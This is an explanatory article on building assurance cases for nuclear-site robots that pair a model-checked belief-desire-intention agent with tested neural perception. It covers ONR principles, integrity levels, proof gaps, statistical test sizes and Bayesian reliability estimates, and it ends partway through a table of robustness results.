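# Assurance cases that combine a formally verified reasoning core with tested neural components

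## What is an assurance case, and why would its evidence be of two kinds?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. In Britain, aerospace firms and the operators of railways, offshore platforms and nuclear sites all write safety cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects the nuclear sites, explains in its consultation draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026) that the standard site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case.

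This argument is harder to write for robots that combine a symbolic core, a program that decides by explicit rules, with neural components, whose behaviour comes from training data. Engineers can prove mathematically that the symbolic core follows its rules, but they depend on tests for the neural components. The safety case must then combine a proof with test results, and it is unclear how much confidence its conclusion deserves, or whether the less trustworthy component alone determines that confidence.

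### An argument about a waste silo

The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering: Systems and software assurance: Assurance case*, requires an assurance case to contain a top-level claim, evidence, reasoning that connects the two through layers of smaller claims, and explicit assumptions. It does not set requirements for their quality, so an assurance case can meet the standard and still contain a bad argument.

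Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is a notation for drawing such an argument as a tree. Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, defines a claim in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* as a statement that a reader can judge true or false, such as "unit testing is complete". An argument explains the approach to supporting a claim, and evidence is a pointer to something like a hardware reliability report. The common alternative, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), uses goals, strategies and solutions in place of claims, arguments and evidence.

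ONR's *Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems* (2018), a talk to a nuclear robotics workshop, contains a small hypothetical example. A crane lowers a grab into an old silo to lift out radioactive waste. Hydrogen can build up in the silo, and a sudden release could ignite and breach the containment. Three things protect against this: passive ventilation, an injection of argon to make the atmosphere inert, and a programmable device that limits how deep the grab can go, so that it cannot dig craters. In outline, the case runs:

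- **Claim:** the risk from a build-up and release of hydrogen is as low as reasonably practicable.
  - **Sub-claim:** there is enough defence in depth. *Argument:* three lines of protection exist, and they are independent of one another.
  - **Sub-claim:** the quality of each protection matches its importance. *Argument:* the case ranks each protection by how much safety leans on it.
  - **Sub-claim:** each protection is adequately justified. *Evidence, for the depth limiter:* analysis of its source code, independent tests that revealed no dangerous failures, and a study of how its hardware can fail.

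The top claim needs all three sub-claims, although the protections can stand in for one another, so if the depth limiter fails, the ventilation and the argon are still in place. The defence-in-depth claim therefore depends on the protections being independent. If one fault could disable two of them, the claim would be false even if every item of evidence were in order.

### Hazards, demands and integrity levels

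A hazard is anything that could harm people, such as the hydrogen in the silo. A safety function is a job that must be done to prevent or limit the harm from one identified hazard. In the silo, that job is to keep the hydrogen from igniting and breaching the containment. The function is separate from the equipment that performs it, which in this case is the ventilation, the argon system and the depth limiter. A demand is an occasion when such equipment has to act. The depth limiter faces a demand when a crane driver sends the grab too low, and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it then fails to stop the grab.

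IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Intertek (2026) gives the reliability band for each level for functions that act rarely, which in this standard means about once a year or less (Yokogawa, *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System*).

| Level | pfd (low demand) | In words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | one failure in 10 to 100 demands |
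| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | one failure in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

Each level also has its own requirements for how engineers develop the system. For functions that act often or continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at SIL 1. This matters for robots because collision avoidance on a moving vehicle may have to act many times an hour, whereas an emergency cut-out may not be needed for years.

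In the silo example, ONR gives the ventilation the top safety class, the argon the middle one and the depth limiter the lowest, where the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. The case relies least on the limiter, which is the most complex of the three and the only programmable device.

### How low the risk has to go

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is shorthand for a legal duty. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's general workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against the National Coal Board. Under this test, the owner weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble of averting it, and may stop reducing it only when the sacrifice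 is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* reduces this to two questions for inspectors: what more could the operator do, and why shouldn't the operator do it? The operator's ability to afford a measure does not count. For familiar equipment, following recognised good practice usually answers both questions. For novel equipment, good practice is only a starting point. A robot that steers by neural network is clearly novel, so its operator has to answer both questions in detail, including why a cheap mechanical stop around the robot would not be worth having.

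### The two legs

Simple hardware fails mostly at random, so engineers can estimate how often it will fail. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors, by contrast traces software failures to faults already in the program, which appear when particular input values send the computer down a faulty path. Two identical copies with the same inputs will tend to fail together. A program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) therefore depends on its operational profile, the distribution of situations it will meet in use, so the same code can be reliable in one plant and dangerous in another.

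The usual reliability calculations rarely work for such systems, so ONR expects a justification with two "legs". The first is production excellence, which means showing that the supplier built the system well. The supplier must have followed current standards, run a proper quality system, and had every function tested, with people outside the design team checking the result against the specification. The second is independent confidence building, in which a team with no ties to the supplier searches the finished product for faults, preferably with different methods, by analysing the code and by assessing or running tests.

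If one leg is strong, ONR can ask less of the other, but both have to be sound, and evidence from one can affect the assessment of the other. If the independent team finds many faults, that counts against the supplier's whole process. The operator then has to correct those faults and go back through the process looking for similar ones.

A robust justification can greatly increase a component's credit, which is the reliability that a safety argument claims for it. Without such a justification, ONR generally limits the credit for a computer-based system to a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.3, which is close to none. With one, the best pfd that ONR considers justifiable for any single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴. In July, ONR (2026) proposed renaming these systems "programmable safety systems", with final principles due by the end of the year.

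### A robot with rules and a network

Suppose a wheeled robot inspects drums in a waste store. A camera feeds images to a neural network, which turns each one into a few interface predicates. These are true-or-false statements such as "obstacle ahead", "drum in view" and "drum damaged". They go to the symbolic core, which in this design is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

Beliefs, desires and intentions are terms from psychology, but here they refer to lists of symbols. A belief is a statement that the program currently stores as true. A desire is a goal, such as "inspect every drum". An intention is a plan that the program has selected and is carrying out. A programmer writes the plans in advance and attaches a condition to each. For example, if the goal is to reach the next drum and "obstacle ahead" is not among the beliefs, the agent drives forward one metre. The agent repeatedly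 updates its beliefs from the predicates, picks a plan whose condition holds, and carries out the next step.

Three predicates allow only eight combinations of belief, and the plans are finite and written down. An engineer can therefore state a property exactly, such as that the agent never issues "drive forward" while it believes "obstacle ahead". The engineer can then use program model checking, which runs the actual program through every reachable state, to confirm that the property always holds.

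The network cannot be proved correct in the same way. Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what an obstacle is, so there is no statement to prove. The number of possible images, 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ for a grey-scale image of 640 by 480 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, would not by itself rule out a proof, since plenty of proofs cover infinitely many cases. Formal tools can establish narrower facts, such as that slight changes in brightness do not change the label the network gives one particular image, but that label may be wrong. Developers therefore test the network on many images whose right answers people already know, and count the mistakes.

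Luckcuck (2019) made a similar distinction in *Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics*, which reports on a workshop of nuclear operators, roboticists and ONR staff. Techniques that learn their choices from data can be more flexible and efficient than those that require engineers to define the choices in advance, but they are much less predictable. Luckcuck advises concentrating on the system's decisions, but assumes that the sensors supply correct information about the environment.

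In the drum store, the network has to make that assumption true. If it misses a pallet in the aisle, the agent never forms the belief "obstacle ahead" and selects "drive forward", so the robot hits the pallet despite obeying every rule. The proof is still valid because it was about the agent's beliefs, not what was actually in the aisle. If the network instead detects an obstacle that isn't there, the robot merely stops. Even that is a problem in a nuclear building because, as Luckcuck points out, a failed robot can bring people back into the place it was meant to keep them out of.

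### Reliability and confidence

Reliability, which is how often something fails, is easy to confuse with confidence, which is how sure anyone can be of that figure.

If a component has a pfd of *p*, the chance that it handles *n* independent test demands drawn from its operational profile without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 10⁻⁴ and *n* = 46,000, this chance is about 0.01. Testers who see no failures can then claim a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better with 99% confidence, which leaves a doubt (one minus the confidence) of 1%. With *n* = 7,000, the chance is about 0.5, so they can make the same claim with only 50% confidence.

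ONR wants about 46,000 tests when statistical testing is part of the justification for a safety system, but may accept 7,000 for a best estimate in a plant-wide risk calculation. The claimed reliability is the same in both cases, and the extra 39,000 tests only increase confidence in it.

Model checking the BDI agent yields no failure rate, because it either shows that the agent keeps the rule in every case or finds a case where it doesn't. The remaining doubt is about whether the engineers stated the right property and whether the checking tool has a bug. The network has a failure rate above zero, and there is also doubt about what that rate is. Anyone arguing from both components has to explain how the two sorts of doubt combine, which depends on how the components are connected.

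### Three arrangements

In the drum store, the core depends on the network because the agent has no other source of beliefs about the aisle. A safe journey therefore requires both correct predicates and correct decisions, and even a flawless agent cannot compensate if the network misses a pallet.

The components can also work in parallel. The agent could have its own laser rangefinder, with either the rangefinder channel or the camera channel able to stop the robot, an arrangement called one-out-of-two (1oo2). A collision then requires both channels to miss the same obstacle, which could be far rarer than either missing it alone, provided that the same conditions do not cause both to miss it. That is hard to show. At the Sizewell B power station, the reactor protection had to reach a pfd of 10⁻⁷, typically 10⁻³ from a primary system multiplied by 10⁻⁴ from a secondary one, and the justification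 relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two *complex* computer systems are independent enough to multiply their figures.

Alternatively, a guard can bound both components. A guard is a simple, independent device that forces a safe state whatever the main system does. Sellafield's robotic laser cutter, one of the cases in Luckcuck's report, has a "fuse curtain" that removes the power if the laser cuts outside the safe area. For that hazard, the safety argument can rely on the curtain without assuming that the planning software works correctly.

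Independence has to be built in here too. ONR's slides on separating control from protection begin with a robot joint whose control and protection share a controller, memory and power supply. The next design has two controllers, but both read the same angle sensor, so one bad reading could mislead them both. Later designs give protection its own sensor, and then its own brake. A guard on the drum-store robot would give no real protection if it took its warning from the same camera and the same network as the control system.

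## What does a proof about the reasoning core establish?

A proof about the symbolic core covers the agent's decisions for any beliefs it holds, but not whether those beliefs are true. The proof also depends on things it doesn't cover, such as the code that delivers the beliefs. Most of the bugs researchers have found in verified software were in things the proofs didn't cover.

### Checking the drum-store agent

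Gwendolen is a programming language for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, and Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a program model checker for agents written in it. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used them on a rescue robot, a satellite and a car's cruise control. The same method would work on the robot in the drum store.

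A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a body, for example:

`+!inspect : { B obstacle_ahead } ← stop`

The trigger, "+!inspect", is the arrival of the goal to inspect the drums. The guard, in braces, requires the agent to believe (B) that an obstacle is ahead. The body is the action, "stop". The goal stays active until the agent achieves it, so the agent chooses among its plans again in each reasoning cycle.

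Suppose the robot carries a radiation meter as well as a camera, and the agent receives four interface predicates: "obstacle ahead", "drum in view", "drum damaged" and "radiation high". That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs per cycle. The engineers write four rules, and the agent follows the first one that applies:

1. If radiation is high, reverse one metre.
2. If there is an obstacle ahead, stop.
3. If there is a drum in view and it is damaged, photograph it.
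4. Otherwise, drive forward one metre.

The property to be proved is that whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle ahead, it stops. In AJPF's property language, this is □(B obstacle_ahead → ◇ A stop). The box means "at every moment", the diamond means "then or later", and "A stop" means that the agent's latest action was to stop. The diamond is necessary because a new belief arrives a moment before the agent can respond to it.

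To run the check, an engineer uses the interface code to list every belief that can arrive from outside, then replaces the camera, the network and the radiation meter with a stand-in that supplies a random selection of those beliefs each time the agent acts. AJPF runs the agent on a modified Java virtual machine. At each random choice, it saves the program's state, follows one of the sixteen outcomes, and later returns to follow the others. Ten cycles allow 16¹⁰ sequences of inputs, about a trillion, but most of them lead back to states that AJPF has already explored. The check ends when there are no new states to explore.

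The four rules fail this check. If "radiation high" and "obstacle ahead" both stay true, the robot keeps reversing and never stops. Moving rule 2 to the top solves the problem:

| Beliefs | Inputs | First draft | Rule 2 moved to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, high radiation | 4 | Reverse | Stop |
| Obstacle, no high radiation | 4 | Stop | Stop |
| No obstacle, high radiation | 4 | Reverse | Reverse |
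| Neither, damaged drum in view | 1 | Photograph | Photograph |
| Neither, anything else | 3 | Drive forward | Drive forward |

The failed check shows only that the rules and the property conflict. The engineers have to decide which is wrong, and backing away from radiation might be the better response if the robot can detect obstacles behind it. The first draft would have passed a weaker requirement, that the agent never drives forward while it believes there is an obstacle.

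AJPF also tries inputs that make no sense, such as "drum damaged" without "drum in view", which is useful because a neural network could well produce them. The cruise-control agent that Dennis and colleagues checked also had four incoming beliefs, and their check included the case where the driver brakes and accelerates at once. They proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the car is a safe distance from the one in front.

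On the satellite, the AJPF check exposed errors that testing in simulation and on a physical test rig had missed. As a result, the team added plans for rapidly changing information, such as a new fault report from a thruster that the agent had just fixed.

The main drawback of this kind of proof is computing time. Verifying one satellite property with no thruster failures took 10 seconds and 33 states. Verifying a different property when any of the three thrusters could fail took nearly 80 minutes and 16,609 states. Each extra predicate doubles the number of inputs, so the proof is practical only if the interface between the network and the agent stays small.

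### From beliefs to the world

Dennis and colleagues deliberately prove properties of the agent's beliefs. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of the real world, and users of the proof might never notice the assumptions in that model. A proof about the agent's choices needs only a list of possible inputs, and engineers can state any assumptions about the world separately.

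For example, their rescue robot searches a grid of nine squares for a trapped person. Model checking established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, they had to add three assumptions: the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square, it is always right about which square it is in, and the person stays still. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the robot and the person might never be in the same square together.

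For the drum store, the equivalent argument is:

- **Proved:** whenever the agent believes there is an obstacle, it issues "stop".
- **Assumed:** whenever there is an obstacle in the robot's path, the agent comes to believe it in time.
- **Assumed:** whenever the agent issues "stop", the robot halts before it hits anything.
- **Conclusion:** the robot never drives into an obstacle.

The conclusion needs all three premises. The second uses "whenever", so it must hold every time the neural network is used in the situation it describes, whereas tests can only support a claim that the network is right most of the time. Dennis and colleagues recognised this mismatch. They hoped to extend their method to statements that begin "assuming data from sensors is correct 98% of the time", but left that for future work.

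One benefit of keeping the proof about the agent separate from the network is that the proof still holds after the developers retrain the network, provided that the same predicates arrive through the same interface. Only the second premise then needs new evidence.

### What else the proof leaves open

Even the first premise relies on more than the agent's code:

| Gap | How it could matter in the drum store | Evidence that could narrow it |
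|---|---|---|
| Specification | The property covers obstacles ahead, but the robot also reverses | Hazard analysis, review by plant staff, checks on deliberately broken rules |
| Environment model | A belief changes at a moment that the stand-in never tried | A broader stand-in, comparison with logs from trials, monitoring in use |
| Checker | A bug makes AJPF skip some states | Trials on agents with known faults, a second checker |
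| Compiler and runtime | The robot's Java virtual machine runs the agent differently from the checker's | A verified compiler, proof about the compiled program, tests on the final computer |
| Timing | The agent issues "stop" three seconds too late | Worst-case timing analysis, measured stopping distances |
| Hardware | A memory fault corrupts a belief, or the brake fails | Failure-rate data, self-tests, a separate guard |

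In an assurance case, each row becomes a sub-claim that needs its own evidence. The AJPF result supports only the claim that the agent's code has the property.

The environment model needs particular care. Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time, so beliefs change only when the agent acts. They also picked the inputs by hand, so they could have missed one. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between such models and the world the "reality gap", and regards the operating environment as arguably the biggest external challenge for verification. Even crude simulation can help narrow the gap. Luckcuck cites a robot field test that found 33 bugs, all but one of which could be reproduced in a low-fidelity simulation.

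AJPF checks the program itself rather than a separate model, which avoids one common gap. But as Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) note in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, that program runs as bytecode on a Java virtual machine, which the proof does not cover. Other languages have ways to close this second gap. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, among the early successes of large-scale verification. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete compiled program, which removes the need to trust any compiler. Neither result covers a Java virtual machine, so the developers of a Gwendolen agent would have to extend this work, rewrite the agent in another language or rely on tests.

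### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each is a program that keeps data consistent across several servers, with a machine-checked proof that it follows its protocol, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Around the verified part is a "shim layer", unverified code that connects it to the network and the disk. The researchers read the code and ran it under awkward conditions, such as lost or duplicated network packets. They found 16 bugs:

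| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's developers had assumed that one network read would always return a whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Another crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from the verified program. A function in that code ran out of memory when one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

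Two of the tool bugs could make IronFleet's verifier accept incorrect programs. IronFleet also had a subtler bug in its specification. The researchers changed seven lines to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include discarding duplicates, so two groups of experts had understood the same guarantee differently.

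Fonseca and colleagues found that even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the zero in the first row suggests that proof works well on the part it covers. The rest of the table needs more caution because the study covered only three systems, all research prototypes, and did not look for bugs in the operating systems or hardware. The counts show where to look for faults, but not the probability that a verified program has none.

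In the drum store, the counterpart of the shim layer is the code that turns the network's output into predicates and the agent's "stop" into a brake signal. If a camera message is lost and this code repeats the last value, the agent will continue to treat the aisle as clear. Chapar had a similar bug, in which lost packets left users reading out-of-date data. Such code is often short. In the three systems, the components at the edge of the proof typically came to a few hundred lines, and the researchers built a test kit for them that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

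### Generating evidence from a model of the robot

A proof can also go out of date. If the developers change the robot's software and nobody repeats the verification, the assurance case will cite a result about an older version. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automate most of the work of keeping the assurance case up to date with the software.

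Yan and colleagues' method starts from a model of the control software in RoboChart, a mathematically precise notation that describes a robot's behaviour as states and transitions. An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English by filling in a template. A program translates the requirement into a formal assertion and passes it to FDR (a model checker for interacting processes), PRISM (a model checker for probabilities) or Isabelle (a theorem prover), whichever is suitable. Another program adds the result to the assurance case as evidence for the matching claim. If a requirement changes, someone has to rewrite it by hand, but the rest of the update is automatic. They tried the method on an unscrewing robot, a mail-delivery robot, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire.

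This evidence is about the model, but the robot runs a program that may not match it. AJPF does not have this gap. For example, Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reports bugs in other developers' implementations in *finding bugs in raft implementations*. An assurance case that uses RoboChart results therefore needs further evidence that the program matches the model, for example from tests that compare their behaviour or from a tool that generates the code from the model.

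### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to take experts years, so developers reserved it for small, critical pieces of software, but that is changing quickly. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how the company's language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the output at a billion lines of Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs.

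Nobody has to read a billion lines of proof if a small program can check them. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. The correctness of the result therefore depends on the checker, not the model. AJPF, however, returns a verdict without a proof that a smaller program could recheck, so the safety case has to rely on AJPF itself.

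For a robot, the main benefit is that it could become practical for developers to extend proof from the symbolic core to the code around it, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs. They estimate that verifying the communication code would have prevented about half of the shim-layer bugs. In the drum store, developers might write proofs for the message-handling code and the software that decodes camera images, and repeat them after every update.

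According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs which call the libraries at 239 specified points exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. They do not rule out other kinds of bugs. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of processor and the Linux operating system. A robot with a different type of processor would need new proofs.

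"Does not crash" is also an unusually convenient property because it means the same thing for every library. An image decoder could satisfy it and still return a scrambled picture. To rule that out, someone has to specify what a correct picture is. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have a stake in this claim, but the specification bugs in IronFleet and Chapar support it.

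Even if proofs became easier to produce, the neural component would still lack a specification. Engineers could prove that the network's software never crashes and does all its arithmetic correctly, but the network could still classify a picture of a pallet as a clear aisle.

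## What can testing establish about a neural component?

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a neural network fails, for example how often the drum-store network misses a pallet in the aisle. The limit holds only if the tests match the robot's real work and are independent of one another, if someone can reliably judge whether the network was right, and if the network does not change after testing. Each condition is harder to meet for a neural network than for ordinary software.

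### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose engineers want to claim that the network's pfd is below *p*. A demand here is one occasion when an obstacle is in the robot's path and the network has to detect it in time. A network with a pfd of *p* or worse has at most a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent demands, so the engineers can make their claim with confidence *C* once

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*.

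Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, the minimum *n* is about 3/*p* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%.

Tolerating a failure requires a longer test. If the engineers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they have to count the chance of seeing either none or one, so the condition becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − *C*. At 99% confidence, this takes about 44% more demands than a test that tolerates no failures. They have to decide in advance because, if they extend the test only after a failure in the shorter one, a bad network gets two chances to pass.

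| Claimed pfd | No failures, 95% | No failures, 99% | One failure, 99% | Time for the 99% test with no failures, at one demand a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 660 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 6,600 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 66,000 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6.6 million | nearly 9 years |

Even a month of flawless testing supports only a fairly weak claim about a robot that is always moving. If the robot meets 20 obstacles an hour, then with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ it could miss one every 500 hours on average. That is 2 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, 200 times the highest rate that SIL 1 permits for a function in frequent use. On these figures, the safety case would have to rely on something besides the network to prevent collisions.

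Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of an airliner, around 10⁻⁹ per hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, shows that the testing would take impossibly long. By the rule above, 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years. Redundancy does not reduce the testing needed, because multiplying the failure rates of two programs assumes they fail independently, and checking that assumption would take just as much testing.

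Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different argument. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, the program has only an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. They also doubted that other evidence, such as a good development process, could raise confidence from that level to the level ultrahigh dependability requires.

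### Adding what the engineers already know

A 95% confidence level for a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) means that software with a worse pfd would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). The probability that the pfd is as good as claimed is a different quantity, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before testing. In Bayesian inference, the assessor accounts for this by giving each possible pfd a prior probability, then adjusting those probabilities according to how well each pfd predicts the test results.

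Few people could defend a complete set of prior probabilities for a new neural network. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs the evidence can justify, then calculates the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

For example, suppose that experience with similar networks makes an assessor 50% sure that the pfd is 10⁻⁵ or better, and the assessor can say nothing more. The claim to be supported is a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or better. The most pessimistic prior puts half the probability at exactly 10⁻⁵ and the other half just above 10⁻⁴, where the claim is false but the network has the best chance of passing anyway. After *n* demands without failure, confidence in the claim is

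0.5(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.5(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.5(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This comes to 65% after 7,000 demands and 98% after 46,000. If the assessor had started only 10% sure, 46,000 demands would bring the confidence to 87%. If the assessor's only belief is a 50% chance that the pfd is 10⁻⁴ or better, no amount of testing raises the worst-case confidence, because half the probability could lie at 10⁻⁴ and the other half barely above it, and testing cannot distinguish two nearly equal pfds.

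Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, address the related question of how likely the software is to handle the next *m* demands correctly. Their general solution is a formula that accepts any number of past successes and failures, and beliefs about any number of pfd ranges. They warn that the most pessimistic prior for one claim may not be the most pessimistic for another, so the assessor has to repeat the calculation for each claim.

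*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method for events that a robot has never experienced, such as a catastrophic failure. The method combines partial prior beliefs with a record without failures to calculate lower and upper limits on the event's rate. The robot can recalculate both limits during a mission, as the paper demonstrates with an underwater vehicle that maintains offshore wind turbines.

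A proof can justify some probability that the symbolic core has no faults at all. If an assessor puts that probability at 50%, failure-free tests cannot lower it, so there is at least an even chance that the core will never fail, however long it runs. This kind of argument is not available for the network. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, reject it for neural networks because their failures are too easy to find. Even a network with an excellent probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵ has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of handling the next million demands without failure.

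### Video frames are not demands

At ten frames a second, the drum-store camera takes 46,000 pictures in about 77 minutes. If the robot spends five seconds approaching each obstacle, those pictures show at most 920 approaches. With no misses, 920 demands support a pfd of about 5 × 10⁻³ at 99% confidence, fifty times higher than 10⁻⁴. If the testers used the same three pallets throughout, 920 overstates the number of independent demands.

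*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimated failure probability can depend on whether repeated runs are treated as independent. It tested three language models that read official web pages and list the hazard statements for a chemical. Each model received nine substances ten times each, and 267 of the 270 calls produced a usable result. The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs. Treating those runs as independent put its failure probability between 0.0005 and 0.036, depending on the prior. Counting each substance once widened the range to 0.004–0.335. All seven of Gemini-2.5-Flash's failures came from one substance, so they were closer to one independent failure than to seven.

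Salako and Zhao show how misleading test results can be when they depend on one another. Their model has two parameters, the pfd and the probability that a failure follows a failure. In the extreme case, every result repeats the first, so a system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

They then considered three assessors who each see a 5% chance that successive test results are positively correlated. As failure-free tests accumulate, each assessor's worst-case confidence that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 10⁻⁴ or lower rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. A very long perfect record may mean that the tests are too easy or that nobody is noticing the failures. More of the same tests cannot show which explanation is right, but a more varied set could.

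### Testing the right situations

The demands also have to come from the robot's operational profile. Suppose the network misses one pallet in 10,000 in good light and one in 100 in dim light. If 1% of encounters happen in dim light, its pfd is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. If broken lamps raise that share to 10%, the pfd becomes about 1.1 × 10⁻³.

Developers often test to find faults rather than to measure reliability. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, illustrates the difference with a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of faults found is therefore a poor measure of reliability.

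A set of deliberately difficult images has the same limitation, and so does a typical training set, which developers balance so that the network sees plenty of every category. Both can still be used. For example, testers can stage half of their trials in dim aisles, then weight the results by how often dim aisles occur in the store. This gives more information about the dangerous cases without distorting the estimate, as long as the weights are right. To set the weights, someone has to measure the lighting, the kinds of obstacle and the layout of the actual building.

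### Judging the answers

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was correct. People usually label the images by hand, and they make mistakes. If they overlook a random 10% of the network's failures, 46,000 tests with no observed failures support a pfd of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, only slightly worse than the 10⁻⁴ they would otherwise support.

Mistakes that the labeller and the network share are more serious, because testing does not count them as failures. For example, a pallet under a grey dust sheet could look like bare floor to both. Adding labellers may not help because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they all share. In the drum store, the testers can avoid this problem by placing the pallets themselves and recording their positions. A simulator also supplies the right answer automatically, but Bensalem and colleagues caution that a photo-realistic image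 is not necessarily realistic. The testers would have to show that the network behaves the same way on simulated and real images.

### Estimating reliability from robustness

The tests so far use each image once. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extract more from each labelled image by also testing slight variations of it. A network is robust if such variations do not change its answer. Their method has four steps:

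1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that everything in it should have the same right answer.
2. Use operational data to estimate Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*.
3. Sample inputs from the cell and measure λᵢ, the fraction that the network gets wrong.
4. Add up the cells, weighted by use: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

The result, λ, is the probability of misclassification per input. Dong and colleagues tried the method on three small problems in which a network classifies points on a square. For the first, a challenge from the engineering company Siemens, they used 62,500 cells.

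| Problem | Ordinary test error | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by use (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

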